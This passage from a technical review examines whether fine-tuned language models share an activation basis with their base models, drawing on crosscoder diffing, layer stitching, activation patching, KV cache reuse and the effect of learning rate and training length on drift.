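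*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports these cosines for a small model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet and its fine-tuned version. Among shared features, which have directions of similar length in both models, the cosines peaked near 1, which is hard to reconcile with a large global rotation. But the distribution also had a broad tail that extended below zero. If the crosscoder captures a feature with a negative cosine accurately, that feature activates on the same text in both models but points in roughly opposite directions, so a patch would give the receiving layers the reverse of the signal they normally receive.

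Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret features in the tail as features that both models have but use differently. Many of these features activate in specific contexts, often on a single token, so narrow concepts may fall in the tail more often than broad ones such as harm or truth. They present these findings as preliminary. The cosines also come from a fitted dictionary, whose features may not match the ones the models use.

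Crosscoders also find features whose direction has almost no length in one of the models. It is tempting to treat a "chat-only" feature of this kind as something fine-tuning created. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that most of these features in a standard crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B were also present in the base model. The cause is the penalty that keeps features sparse, which charges each active feature

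fⱼ (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖)

This can produce false chat-only features in two ways:

- *Complete Shrinkage*: a feature that is weak in the base model may not reduce the reconstruction error enough to justify the penalty. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the chat activation and 0.1 to the base activation, with fⱼ = 1 and a penalty weight of 0.3. The crosscoder minimises (1 − r_chat)² + (0.1 − r_base)² + 0.3(r_chat + r_base), where the r's are the lengths of the two directions. The best values are 0.85 for the chat model and 0 for the base, so the base model's share disappears.
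- *Latent Decoupling*: the crosscoder can represent one shared concept with a chat-only feature plus one or more features for the base model. The penalty can be the same as for a single shared feature, so training has no reason to prefer the simpler description.

Minder and colleagues tested for both problems with a method they call Latent Scaling. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they scaled its chat contribution, fⱼ d_chat,j, to best fit the base model's reconstruction error. They did the same for the base model's reconstruction, then divided each scaling factor by the corresponding one for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model. Many of the 3,176 chat-only features in the standard crosscoder had ratios as high as those of shared features, which means they are present in the base model too. Some had a base-only counterpart with a cosine similarity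 of 1.

These features, wrongly labelled chat-only, are evidence for a shared basis. Latent Scaling tests whether the chat model's direction is also present in the base model with the same pattern of activity, so a high ratio means that the direction carries a similar signal in both models.

To avoid the problem, Minder and colleagues removed the penalty and kept only the most active features in each batch of text, a method called BatchTopK. Most of the chat-only features that remained passed both tests, and many had clear meanings, such as false statements by the user or requests for harmful instructions. About 40% of them were active mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

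Even with BatchTopK, some chat-only features may be old directions that respond to different text after fine-tuning. A crosscoder uses the same strength fⱼ for both models, so one shared feature can't describe a direction that responds to different text in each. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this case from a feature that fine-tuning created.

### From one direction to the whole vector

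The success of reused probes is good evidence against a large global rotation, but weak evidence that patching a whole activation will work. A probe reduces thousands of coordinates to one number, which is unaffected by changes perpendicular to w. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos measured an average cosine of 0.79 to 0.96 between the base and distilled models' activations. For two vectors of equal length, that corresponds to a distance of 28 to 65% of their length. A full patch inserts all of that difference, and the receiving model's attention heads and neurons respond to many directions that don't affect the probe.

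A more limited patch has stronger support. If w has length 1, an experimenter can replace only the component along it:

x_B → x_B + (w·x_A − w·x_B) w

The patch then leaves the part of model B's activation perpendicular to w unchanged. It helps to know that a probe along w works in both models and that steering along w affects B as expected. The average score along w also has to match between the models, because a constant shift would alter the patched activation even though it leaves AUC unchanged.

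In experiments on factual statements, Du and colleagues found that a base model and its fine-tuned version can have very similar truth directions even when copying a whole activation vector from one to the other often fails. As well as transferring truth directions, they copied the full residual-stream vector at one layer and token from a true statement in one model into a false statement in the other, and measured whether the answer moved towards "TRUE". Patches from the base model into the fine-tuned one almost always worked, but patches from the fine-tuned model into the base model often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning kept the old representations of knowledge and added new ones that the base model can't use. The failures could also come from other parts of the copied vector interfering with the base model's processing.

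Matching every feature in a dictionary would still miss some of the differences between the two models' activations. Minder and colleagues gave the chat model's later layers the base model's activations and measured how far the output probabilities moved from their normal values. Replacing the base part of the crosscoder's reconstruction with the chat part removed 59% of this gap over full responses. Replacing only the remainder, which the crosscoder didn't reconstruct, removed slightly more. Over the first nine tokens of a response, replacing the reconstruction removed much more of the gap than replacing the remainder. The later layers therefore depend on differences that the dictionary doesn't describe, particularly after the first few tokens, and a full patch copies those differences too.

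## Can one model's later layers run on the other's activations?

A base model's later layers can usually run on a fine-tuned model's activations, and vice versa. The resulting hybrids produce fluent text, but how much of the fine-tuned behaviour they keep varies widely between models. A hybrid may perform worse because its later layers decode the activations incorrectly, or because the activations lack information those layers need.

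### Stitching without a trained layer

Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, credits the technique to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) and Bansal and colleagues (2021). Researchers can place a small trained layer at the junction to translate between the two networks. If the hybrid works with this layer, a translation exists, but the networks may not share a basis. Identity stitching passes the activations on unchanged, so it directly tests whether the networks share a basis.

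Identity stitching gives the same result as patching the full residual stream at every token, because the patch overwrites everything the receiving model's early layers wrote to the stream. Laubrock points this out and treats his stitching and patching results as coming from the same intervention, not as independent tests.

For OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, Laubrock built hybrids of the base and supervised fine-tuned checkpoints, varying the layer at which one checkpoint took over from the other. Perplexity on 40 texts, which is low when a model predicts text well, stayed between 8.2 and 9.4 for the OLMo 2 hybrids and between 6.0 and 6.7 for Apertus. If the two checkpoints had very different bases, at least some of these hybrids would probably have predicted text much worse.

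Producing fluent text is a fairly easy test, though, because a base model and its fine-tuned version predict the same next token at most positions. A hybrid could pass this test and still lose everything fine-tuning added.

### Zhou's four combinations

Zhou tests the hybrids at points where the two models' most likely next tokens differ. A base model B and a fine-tuned model D continue the same prompt, one most likely token at a time, until their tokens differ. At that point, t⁺ is D's token and t⁻ is B's.

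Zhou then cuts both models at the same layer, usually about 60% of the way through. U_B and U_D are the residual streams that reach the cut in the two models, and L_B and L_D are the layers after it. For any combination of stream and later layers, the score is

Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻)

so a higher value means a stronger preference for D's token. Running all four combinations gives two measurements of what D's later layers contribute:

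Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

Δ_B is the effect of switching to D's later layers when they receive the base model's stream. Δ_D is the effect of the same switch when they receive D's own stream. The difference between them is

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

If C is near zero, the change in the later layers has about the same effect on either stream. If C is positive, the change has more effect on the stream from D's own early layers.

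Attention in the later layers needs keys and values for all the earlier tokens as well as the current one, so Zhou replaces the stream at every token and reruns the whole sequence without a cache. The later layers then compute all their keys and values from the stream they receive, using their own weights. All four combinations use D's final normalisation and output matrix, so these can't cause a difference between them. As a check, Zhou patched each model's own stream back into it, which reproduced the original outputs exactly.

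### Results for released models

Zhou first compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. On 600 prompts, switching to the instruction-tuned later layers raised the score by an average of 0.76 logits on the base model's stream and 2.44 logits on the instruction-tuned model's stream. The difference between these gains, C, averaged 1.68 logits and ranged from 1.25 for Llama to 2.53 for Mistral.

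Keeping the instruction-tuned model's early layers but replacing its later layers with the base model's changed the top token in 52.9% of cases. In the other 47%, the top token stayed the same, even though the test includes only points where the complete models disagree. The base model's later layers can evidently use much of what the instruction-tuned early layers compute.

On the base model's stream, switching the later layers changed the top token in 48.6% of cases. The new top token matched the instruction-tuned model's in 22.3% of all cases and was some other token in about 26%. Those other tokens may be reasonable alternatives, or the later layers may have been processing the base stream badly.

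The result holds wherever Zhou cut the models. The average C was 1.67 with a cut at 40% of the depth, 1.15 at 80%, and still 0.34 when only the last layer changed. C would naturally shrink as fewer layers are switched. The choice of token matters more, since randomly chosen later disagreements gave only 56% of the effect at the first disagreement.

Zhou also compared seven models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 1,400 prompts and the same cut at layer 19 of 32. The three Tulu checkpoints are successive stages of one training run.

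| Descendant of Llama-3.1-8B | C (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 |
| Meta's Instruct version | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.73 |
| Tulu, final | +2.20 |

OpenMath2 is a version fine-tuned on maths. On maths prompts, its later layers raised the score by 3.43 logits when run on the base model's stream and by 3.28 when run on its own. The difference, C, was −0.15, with an error margin that includes zero. So a large change in the later layers can have its full effect on the base model's stream.

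Extra training doesn't necessarily produce a high C either. Zhou continued training Llama-3.1-8B on code or biomedical text, which improved its prediction of new text in each field by almost 5%. C was −0.002 for the code model and +0.018 for the biomedical model on the 1,400 general prompts. The biomedical model's C rose to 0.28 on biomedical prompts, so dependence on the early layers may appear only on text related to the training.

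### A controlled comparison

The released models differ in their data, training methods and amount of training, so the table can't show which of these affects C. To isolate one factor, Zhou trained pairs of LoRA adapters on identical answers to identical problems. Each answer came in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. In each pair, one adapter learned from prompts that specified the format in ordinary language, and the other from prompts that used an arbitrary code such as "::DAX::". The training settings were the same, and every adapter produced the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

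Zhou trained three pairs of adapters on Qwen3-4B and three on Llama-3.1-8B. In all six pairs, C was higher for the adapter that had learned the codes than for the other adapter, by an average of 5.56 logits on Qwen and 4.18 on Llama. But C was still negative for two of the three Llama adapters trained on codes.

The likely reason is that the base model's early layers already recognise a request for JSON but can't interpret "::DAX::". The adapter has to change the early layers so that they can, and its later layers can come to depend on the resulting information, which is missing from the base model's stream. The weight changes were about the same size in both adapters, so the higher C is unlikely to be due to a larger overall change from the base model.

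### Incompatible layers or missing information?

C can be positive even if both models use exactly the same directions. Suppose the complete base model scores −2 and the complete fine-tuned model scores +4. The table shows three possible results of exchanging layers between them.

| What happens in the hybrids | Base stream, fine-tuned layers | Fine-tuned stream, base layers | Δ_B | Δ_D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
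| The early and late changes simply add up | +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The new late layers use a signal that only the new early layers write, and the base layers ignore it | −2 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Neither set of later layers can read the other model's stream, so the hybrids prefer neither token | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The second row has the highest C, but there the base model's stream doesn't contain the signal, which doesn't require a change of basis. In the third row the layers are completely incompatible, yet C is lower, and Δ_B is positive only because the hybrid has lost the base model's preference for its own token. If the complete models had scored −3 and +3, the same incompatibility would have given a C of exactly zero.

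C therefore doesn't measure compatibility in either direction. Even OpenMath2's result on maths could come from hybrids with no preference between the two models' tokens, if the base model favoured its own token by 3.43 logits and OpenMath2 favoured its own by 3.28. That would be quite a coincidence, but counting how often the hybrid outputs OpenMath2's token would be a better test.

Zhou's most useful control for a changed basis is the fitted rotation described earlier. If the models had used rotated versions of the same basis, alignment would have let each set of later layers use the other model's activations, and the hybrids' scores would have changed substantially. But C was almost the same with alignment (1.615 logits) as without it (1.609).

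This is good evidence against a global rotation as the cause, but it doesn't rule out smaller mismatches. A rotation preserves angles and lengths, so it can't undo fine-tuning that moved two feature directions closer together or stretched one of them. The fit also depends mainly on directions in which the activations vary a lot. If a weak feature such as the earlier plural signal had turned by 30 degrees, the fitted rotation might barely correct it.

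The adapter experiment makes missing information the better explanation for at least part of the effect, since the base model could not interpret the codes. It is less clear how much of the C in released models has the same cause, because instruction tuning may both teach the early layers to extract new information from a prompt and change a few existing directions.

### Hybrids that go beyond both models

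Laubrock's experiments include a clear case of a base model using a fine-tuned model's altered activations. He asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true or false, and scored the answers with d′, the measure of separation Tsatsos used for probes. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative value means the model tends to rank true statements below false ones. On 100 pairs of statements, OLMo 2's base model scored 0.34 and its supervised fine-tune scored 3.09.

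Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's residual stream into the base model after layer 12, but only at the statement's tokens. The base model computed everything at the other tokens and in all later layers. Its score rose to 2.59, which closes 82% of the gap. A random disturbance is very unlikely to make the answers this accurate, so the base model's later layers must have been able to use the corrected representation of the statement.

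In Apertus, by contrast, copying the stream at the statement's tokens closed at most 23% of the gap, while copying it at the tokens after the statement closed 96% by layer 10. So even when two models improve on the same task, the change a patch must carry over may be at different tokens in each.

In Laubrock's other main task, the models judged whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. On summaries of textbook chapters, the Apertus base model scored +0.43 and its supervised fine-tune scored −0.04. A hybrid of the fine-tuned model's first 8 layers and the base model's remaining 24 scored −0.50, below both original models. A hybrid with only the first layer from the fine-tuned model scored +0.73, above both.

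The 8 fine-tuned layers shift the score by (−0.50 − 0.43) / (−0.04 − 0.43), or about 198%, of the gap between the two models. The fine-tuned model doesn't judge authorship this badly itself, so the patch can't have transferred the whole drop from it. Some of the drop must come from combining layers that never trained together. The hybrid also assigned a probability of only 0.39 to the two permitted answers, compared with 0.68 in the base model and 0.83 in the fine-tuned one, which suggests that the combination disturbed it.

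The same problem can go unnoticed when a patch closes less than 100% of the gap, because the result looks normal. If a patch closes 60% of the gap, half of that could come from transferred content and half from a side effect of the combination.

To find out whether stitching disturbs judgments in general, Laubrock tested the hybrids on factual statements that both checkpoints judged about equally well. None of the 14 Apertus hybrids and only one of the 14 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range of the original models. On the textbook summaries, 6 of the 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of the 18 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside that range.

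But this control was easier to pass because the models judged the factual statements well above chance. Their authorship scores were close to chance, where even a slight disturbance can change the order of many texts. Laubrock notes that a near-chance judgment unaffected by fine-tuning would be a better control. For the same reason, a patch that makes a poor model accurate, as in the negation test, is much better evidence of transfer than one that shifts a score near zero.

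### Sharing caches between fine-tuned models

Mixing activations from related models could save a lot of computation. When a service gives the same long document to several fine-tunes of one base model, each has to process it from the beginning. If the others could reuse one model's KV cache, only that model would have to process the document.

Cache sharing tests something different from stitching. A stitched model's later layers receive the other model's residual stream and compute their own keys and values from it. With a shared cache, the receiving model gets the other model's keys and values in every layer and uses its own weights only for the tokens that follow. Sharing could therefore fail because fine-tuning changed the coordinates inside an attention head, even if the residual stream kept its basis.

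*DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested cache sharing within eight pairs of models. The models in each pair shared a base model, and in some pairs one of them was that base. Reusing the whole cache lowered scores sharply. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the receiving model lost more than half its score in most pairs.

However, reusing the other model's cache in a single layer usually did little harm. When Liu and colleagues did this and recomputed the cache in all the other layers, the score fell by more than a tenth for about 11% of layers. These critical layers differed between model pairs but were largely the same across inputs.

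In one example, the critical layers were 16 to 18, 20, and 25 to 27, but recomputing only those layers worked less well than recomputing the whole block from 16 to 27. To start computing at layer 16, the receiving model has to use the sender's residual stream, which amounts to identity stitching. Recomputing three separate groups of layers requires three of these handovers, and each introduces an error that later layers carry forward. With one well-chosen block, the receiving models processed prompts 1.7 to 3.1 times faster with very little loss of quality.

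Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, measured how such errors build up. They gave an updated version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash its predecessor's cache and measured the change in attention output at three layers, as squared error relative to the output's normal size. At layer 37, replacing only that layer's cache produced a change of 0.019. Keeping the updated model's cache at that layer, but using the residual stream from a run in which the earlier layers had used the old caches, produced a change of 0.473. The residual stream also had the larger effect at the other two layers.

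A layer may therefore work well with the other model's cache and still receive a badly altered residual stream from earlier layers. This would explain why sharing the whole cache can do so much damage when sharing it at a single layer usually does little.

The losses in *DroidSpeak* don't come only from incompatibility, though. Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which the receiving model was better than the sender, so the sender's cache may have lacked information that the receiver would have extracted from the text. The receiver still did better with the sender's cache than the sender did alone. In Tao and colleagues' test, where the two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash were closer in ability, sharing the whole cache lowered the HotpotQA score only from 69.3 to 66.3. These models are also much larger, so similar ability may not be the only reason for the smaller loss.

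Tao and colleagues also tested four model updates on a retrieval task. The prompt lists many key-value pairs, and the model has to return the value for one key. The table shows results for 32,000-token prompts. The last column gives the share of the updated model's correct answers that became wrong when it used the older model's cache.

| Update | Accuracy with own cache | Accuracy with older model's cache | Correct answers lost |
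|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 25.5% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55.2% | 13.0% | 78.3% |

The older cache made DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 more accurate overall by turning 24 wrong answers right, but it turned 13 of the model's 49 correct answers wrong. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) also reports both gains and losses in tests of five pairs of related checkpoints, and warns that average accuracy doesn't show which answers stay the same.

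In Tao and colleagues' experiments, the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually repeated the question and scored 0% when it used its own cache. With the post-trained model's cache, it scored 91% on prompts of 2,000 tokens and 35% on prompts of 32,000. That cache contained the instruction to return only the value, which explains why the base model stopped repeating the question. But the instruction didn't specify which value was correct. The base model had to find it among the listed records using attention keys and values that the post-trained model had computed, so the two models' attention coordinates must be largely compatible.

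If the remaining errors came from a fixed linear change of coordinates, a fitted linear map should reduce them. Tao and colleagues tried one, and it didn't consistently improve on passing the cache unchanged. For the DeepSeek-V4.1 update with prompts of 256,000 tokens, the map lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 52.6%. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) also reports a negative result for a linear map between adapters on the same base. A badly fitted map can add errors, so these failures don't prove that the coordinates match exactly.

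The size of the disruption also depends on the task. Tao and colleagues compared the predictions the updated DeepSeek-V4-Flash made from its own cache with those it made from the older version's cache, scoring the difference from 0 (identical) to 100. On educational web text, the difference stayed between 3.0 and 3.6 at all prompt lengths. In the retrieval task, it rose from 2.9 for prompts of 512 tokens to 30.6 for prompts of 32,000. A model can use nearby words and grammar to continue ordinary text, but in the retrieval task it has to find one exact record among many similar ones. A test on ordinary text could miss most of the damage, so the good perplexity of Laubrock's hybrids may hide similar problems.

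Results for smaller models vary too. *KVShareArena* (2026), a benchmark for cache sharing, finds that quality loss differs between receiving models, even two 8-billion-parameter ones. Most methods for repairing a reused cache worked about as well when the cache came from a different version of the model. According to Loos and Eberle, LoRA adapters for maths and question answering lose only a few points when they use the base model's cache.

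These studies mostly measure accuracy, but cache sharing can change a model's behaviour in other ways. Loos and Eberle cite work by Lin and colleagues (2026), who gave instruction-tuned models the caches of their base models. Most of these models became more harmful, and the reused values contributed more to this than the reused keys. An instruction-tuned model can evidently answer from its base model's cache even when that cache lacks the changes that made the model's answers safe.

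## How does compatibility change with longer or faster fine-tuning?

Longer runs and higher learning rates let fine-tuning move a model's weights further from the base model's, so both should make the two models less compatible. The evidence mostly supports this, but the direction in which the weights move seems to matter at least as much as the distance.

### How far can the weights move?

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. At each step, it changes the weight by

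−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, m and √v have the same size and the weight moves by η. If the gradient varies, m is smaller than √v and the weight moves less. (A single step can be several times larger when the gradient suddenly jumps, but that can't last.) T steps can therefore move a weight by roughly ηT at most. This ceiling is 0.01 for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and 1 for 10,000 steps at 10⁻⁴. Most runs raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it towards zero, which roughly halves the ceiling.

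The first run could change a typical weight by up to 60% of its size, and the second by about 60 times its size. These figures assume a typical weight size of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, which is an estimate for a matrix that takes 4,096 input coordinates and produces outputs of about the same size as its inputs. In a real model, the spread of weights differs between matrices.

Weights rarely get near the ceiling, because their gradients often change sign between batches. If the signs were random, a weight would move by only about η√T, which is 0.0003 in the first run and 0.01 in the second. Real training falls between this estimate and the ceiling. In the eight released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models described earlier, the weights of corresponding layers had a cosine similarity above 0.99. If they also had similar lengths, fine-tuning changed them by less than about 14%, or roughly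 0.002 for a typical weight.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 12 epochs (passes through the data) on about 25,000 maths solutions, with a low peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The reported training speed implies batches of 16 solutions and about 19,000 updates, so each weight could move by at most about 0.009, more than half the size of a typical weight. Most weights probably moved less than that, because the model's scores changed little. Its average maths score rose from 36.5 to 37.8, and its average score on general benchmarks fell from 54.1 to 52.7.

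### Why activation drift doesn't follow weight movement

Weight changes of the same size can have very different effects on the activations. Suppose a matrix receives 4,096 coordinates, each +1 or −1, and has weights of size 0.016 with random signs, so each output has size about 1. If every weight changes by 0.001 with a random sign, most of the changes cancel and each output changes by about 0.06. If every change instead has the same sign as the coordinate it multiplies, the changes add up and the output changes by 4.1.

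Training is closer to the second case. The gradient of a weight is its input coordinate multiplied by an error signal shared by all the weights for the same output. On a single example, Adam's first step changes each weight by the learning rate η, in a direction set by the sign of this product, so all the changes move the output the same way. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, that step changes the output by 0.04, and with 10⁻⁴ it changes it by 0.4. The effect on an unrelated input is about 64 times smaller. With a larger batch, the changes are less aligned because the examples have different gradients.

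Activations should drift most on inputs that resemble the training data, even when the weights have barely changed. Later layers can also compensate for earlier ones. If fine-tuning doubles a signal in an early layer and halves the later weights that multiply it, the activations change but the model's output doesn't.

### Runs with the same ceiling

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares four training objectives with the same learning rate and number of epochs, and therefore the same ceiling. One is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Two others, importance-weighted fine-tuning and Dynamic Fine-Tuning, change how much individual examples or tokens count. The fourth, the paper's own method, adds a penalty for each weight matrix:

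λ ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

Here W₀ is the original matrix, V contains the 768 input directions it amplifies most, U contains the corresponding output directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This block covers about 5% of the possible changes to a matrix but accounts for about 20% of the squared gradient in the first attention layer, so changes within the block affect the loss there more than most.

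With the penalty, the average hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct stayed among the closest to their starting point, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning often moved them furthest. The paper reports the same pattern for two larger models. Training with the same learning rate and number of steps can therefore produce different amounts of drift. But the comparison uses a two-dimensional view of average activations, so it misses changes that differ from token to token.

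The "rotation" in the paper's title refers to the output directions in U, measured separately for each weight matrix, not to the activation basis. For the query, value and MLP input matrices, these directions don't lie in the residual stream.

Drift in the average activations also predicted lost abilities poorly. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average score on the general benchmarks fell from 47.3 to 43.8 after Dynamic Fine-Tuning, 42.8 with the penalty and 41.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. Dynamic Fine-Tuning moved the average activations most but preserved these scores best, although it didn't improve the maths score.

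How much fine-tuning changes a model's activations also depends on its earlier training. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) trained small language models on web text and gave some of them an intermediate stage with code mixed in. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Python code, apparently with the same learning rate. Measured by CKA on coding problems, the final layer changed less in the models that had already trained on more code. This pattern held for models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters but was weaker when CKA was measured on web text.

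Less consistent gradients are a more likely reason for this result than smaller ones. A model that already predicts code well has fewer changes to make that would lower the loss on every batch. Smaller gradients alone wouldn't explain the result, because Adam divides by the size of recent gradients.

### Runs with different ceilings

Liu, Neubig and Xiong also fine-tuned their models, without the intermediate stage, on four datasets: LIMA (instructions), Pycode (Python functions), GSM8K (maths problems) and SciQ (science questions). The datasets required different numbers of steps, and the researchers chose a learning rate for each. They then measured the loss on the original web text. The table compares this loss with the ceiling for each run, which is half the peak learning rate times the number of updates.

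| Dataset | Updates | 70M: ceiling | 70M: web loss | 410M: ceiling | 410M: web loss | 1B: ceiling | 1B: web loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 63 | 0.004 | 4.12 | 0.002 | 3.18 | 0.0006 | 2.90 |
| Pycode | 313 | 0.16 | 6.15 | 0.06 | 5.03 | 0.014 | 3.08 |
| GSM8K | 469 | 0.19 | 6.35 | 0.09 | 4.95 | 0.016 | 3.13 |
| SciQ | 855 | 0.34 | 7.70 | 0.26 | 3.65 | 0.038 | 3.20 |

For the smallest and largest models, the web loss rises with the ceiling. But the 410-million-parameter model had its highest ceiling after fine-tuning on SciQ, where its web loss was much lower than after Pycode or GSM8K. The 160-million-parameter model is a similar exception. The ceiling seems useful for identifying very gentle runs, such as those on LIMA, but it doesn't reliably rank the others.

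The smallest model used a peak learning rate of 10⁻³ on Pycode, more than three times the peak during its original training. Its web loss of 6.15 shows that it had become very bad at predicting ordinary text. For the largest model, the best learning rate was 9 × 10⁻⁵, and the web loss stayed within 0.2 of its value after LIMA. The learning rate that works best for the new task can therefore cause severe forgetting in one model and little in another. These runs differ in data and model size as well as learning rate, so they don't isolate the effect of any one factor. Web loss also measures forgetting, which may not match what would happen if the base model's layers received the fine-tuned activations.

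### Does the learning rate matter beyond total movement?

A run of 100 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a run of 10,000 steps at 10⁻⁶ can each move a weight by at most 0.01, but the faster run probably does more damage. One reason is that it moves weights further at random. If gradient signs are random, a weight moves by about η√T, where η is the learning rate and T is the number of steps. That is 0.001 in the fast run and 0.0001 in the slow one. Random changes affect activations less than aligned changes of the same size, but they don't improve the model.

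Step size is another reason. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to each weight. When many layers change by a large amount at once, each also receives changed inputs from the layers before it, which the gradient doesn't account for.

Liu and colleagues derive a bound that shows how step size affects forgetting under ordinary gradient descent. Let J_P be the loss on the original training text and J_T the loss on the fine-tuning data. If the gradient of J_P changes by at most L_P times the distance the weights move, one step on J_T increases J_P by at most

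−η ⟨∇J_P, ∇J_T⟩ + (L_P η²/2) ‖∇J_T‖²

The first term is negative when both losses call for similar changes, and positive when they conflict. The second is the possible cost of taking a finite step. Each step also lowers J_T by at least (η/2)‖∇J_T‖², provided the learning rate is small enough. The squared gradients over the whole run therefore add up to no more than 2/η times the total possible improvement. Adding up the steps gives

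total forgetting ≤ −η Σ ⟨∇J_P, ∇J_T⟩ + L_P η (J_T,start − J_T,best)

If a run follows nearly the same path with a tenth of the learning rate and ten times as many steps, the first term of the bound stays about the same, because it adds up the conflict along the path, but the second is ten times smaller. For the same total movement, a lower learning rate therefore reduces the bound on forgetting. The bound doesn't cover Adam, and it applies to the loss rather than the activations, but the harm from large steps should affect both.

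*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites Ni et al. (2025) and Lin et al. (2025) as evidence that lower learning rates can reduce the damage from supervised fine-tuning. Showing that the learning rate matters beyond its effect on total movement would require training for more steps at lower rates.

### LoRA and the choice of optimiser

The ceiling is different for LoRA, because it trains two small matrices, A and B, and adds (α/r)BA to the original weights. Here r is the rank and α is a scaling factor that the developer chooses. B starts at zero and A at small random values of some size a. After T steps, the entries of B can be as large as ηT, and those of A as large as a + ηT. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products, so the largest possible change to an original weight is about

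α ηT (a + ηT)

With α = 32, a = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, LoRA can change each weight by at most about 0.0004 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.001 for full fine-tuning. At 10⁻⁴, the limits are about 0.35 for LoRA and 0.1 for full fine-tuning. Using the same learning rate for both methods therefore doesn't give them the same limit on weight changes.

This may help explain the LoRA results in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*. With rank 32 and apparently the same low learning rate, LoRA raised the average maths score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 17.6 to only 18.9, while full fine-tuning raised it to 25.7. But LoRA did more damage to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose score on the general benchmarks fell from 55.3 to 48.6 with LoRA and to 51.1 with full fine-tuning.

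In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tracked the direction of the drift during LoRA training. They instructed a model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned the original model on these numbers, without the instruction, and it often acquired the same preference. Over the first 1,000 steps, the average change in its activations became steadily more aligned with the change the instruction caused. The alignment stayed at about 0.1 when the numbers came from a model with a neutral instruction.

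The direction had a similar meaning in the original and fine-tuned models. When Blank and colleagues added the fine-tuned model's average change to the original model, the original model expressed the preference much more often. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along this direction with the original model's, more than half of the preference disappeared. These results are good for a patch along one direction, but the experiments didn't test the rest of the activation.

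Most of these experiments used two epochs of training. When Blank and colleagues extended training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to ten epochs, the results were "less salient". Longer training may have changed what the direction meant, or it may have added changes that a single vector can't describe, but they don't say which. Full fine-tuning produced a weaker and less consistent alignment than LoRA, and the model didn't acquire the preference.

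The optimiser also affected whether the preference transferred. Ordinary gradient descent reached a similarly low training loss without transferring it. A few LoRA parameters had very large gradients and dominated the updates, while Adam scaled them down and allowed the weaker, consistent signal to build up. Two runs can therefore fit the same data equally well and still move the activations in different directions. Blank and colleagues mention another study in which ordinary gradient descent worked after careful tuning, but they couldn't reproduce that result.

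### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In the controlled comparison described earlier, reinforcement learning preserved the neighbourhoods of ordinary text much better than supervised fine-tuning did. The same study, *RL's Razor*, also tested what predicts forgetting by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing their scores on the new task with their scores on unrelated benchmarks. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the share of weights that changed was a consistent predictor of how much a model forgot.

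A better predictor is the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' output probabilities on the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to an output y. A quadratic curve based on this quantity explains 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

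Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it can make a good answer more likely only if the model already produces it sometimes. Supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards answers it would almost never have given.

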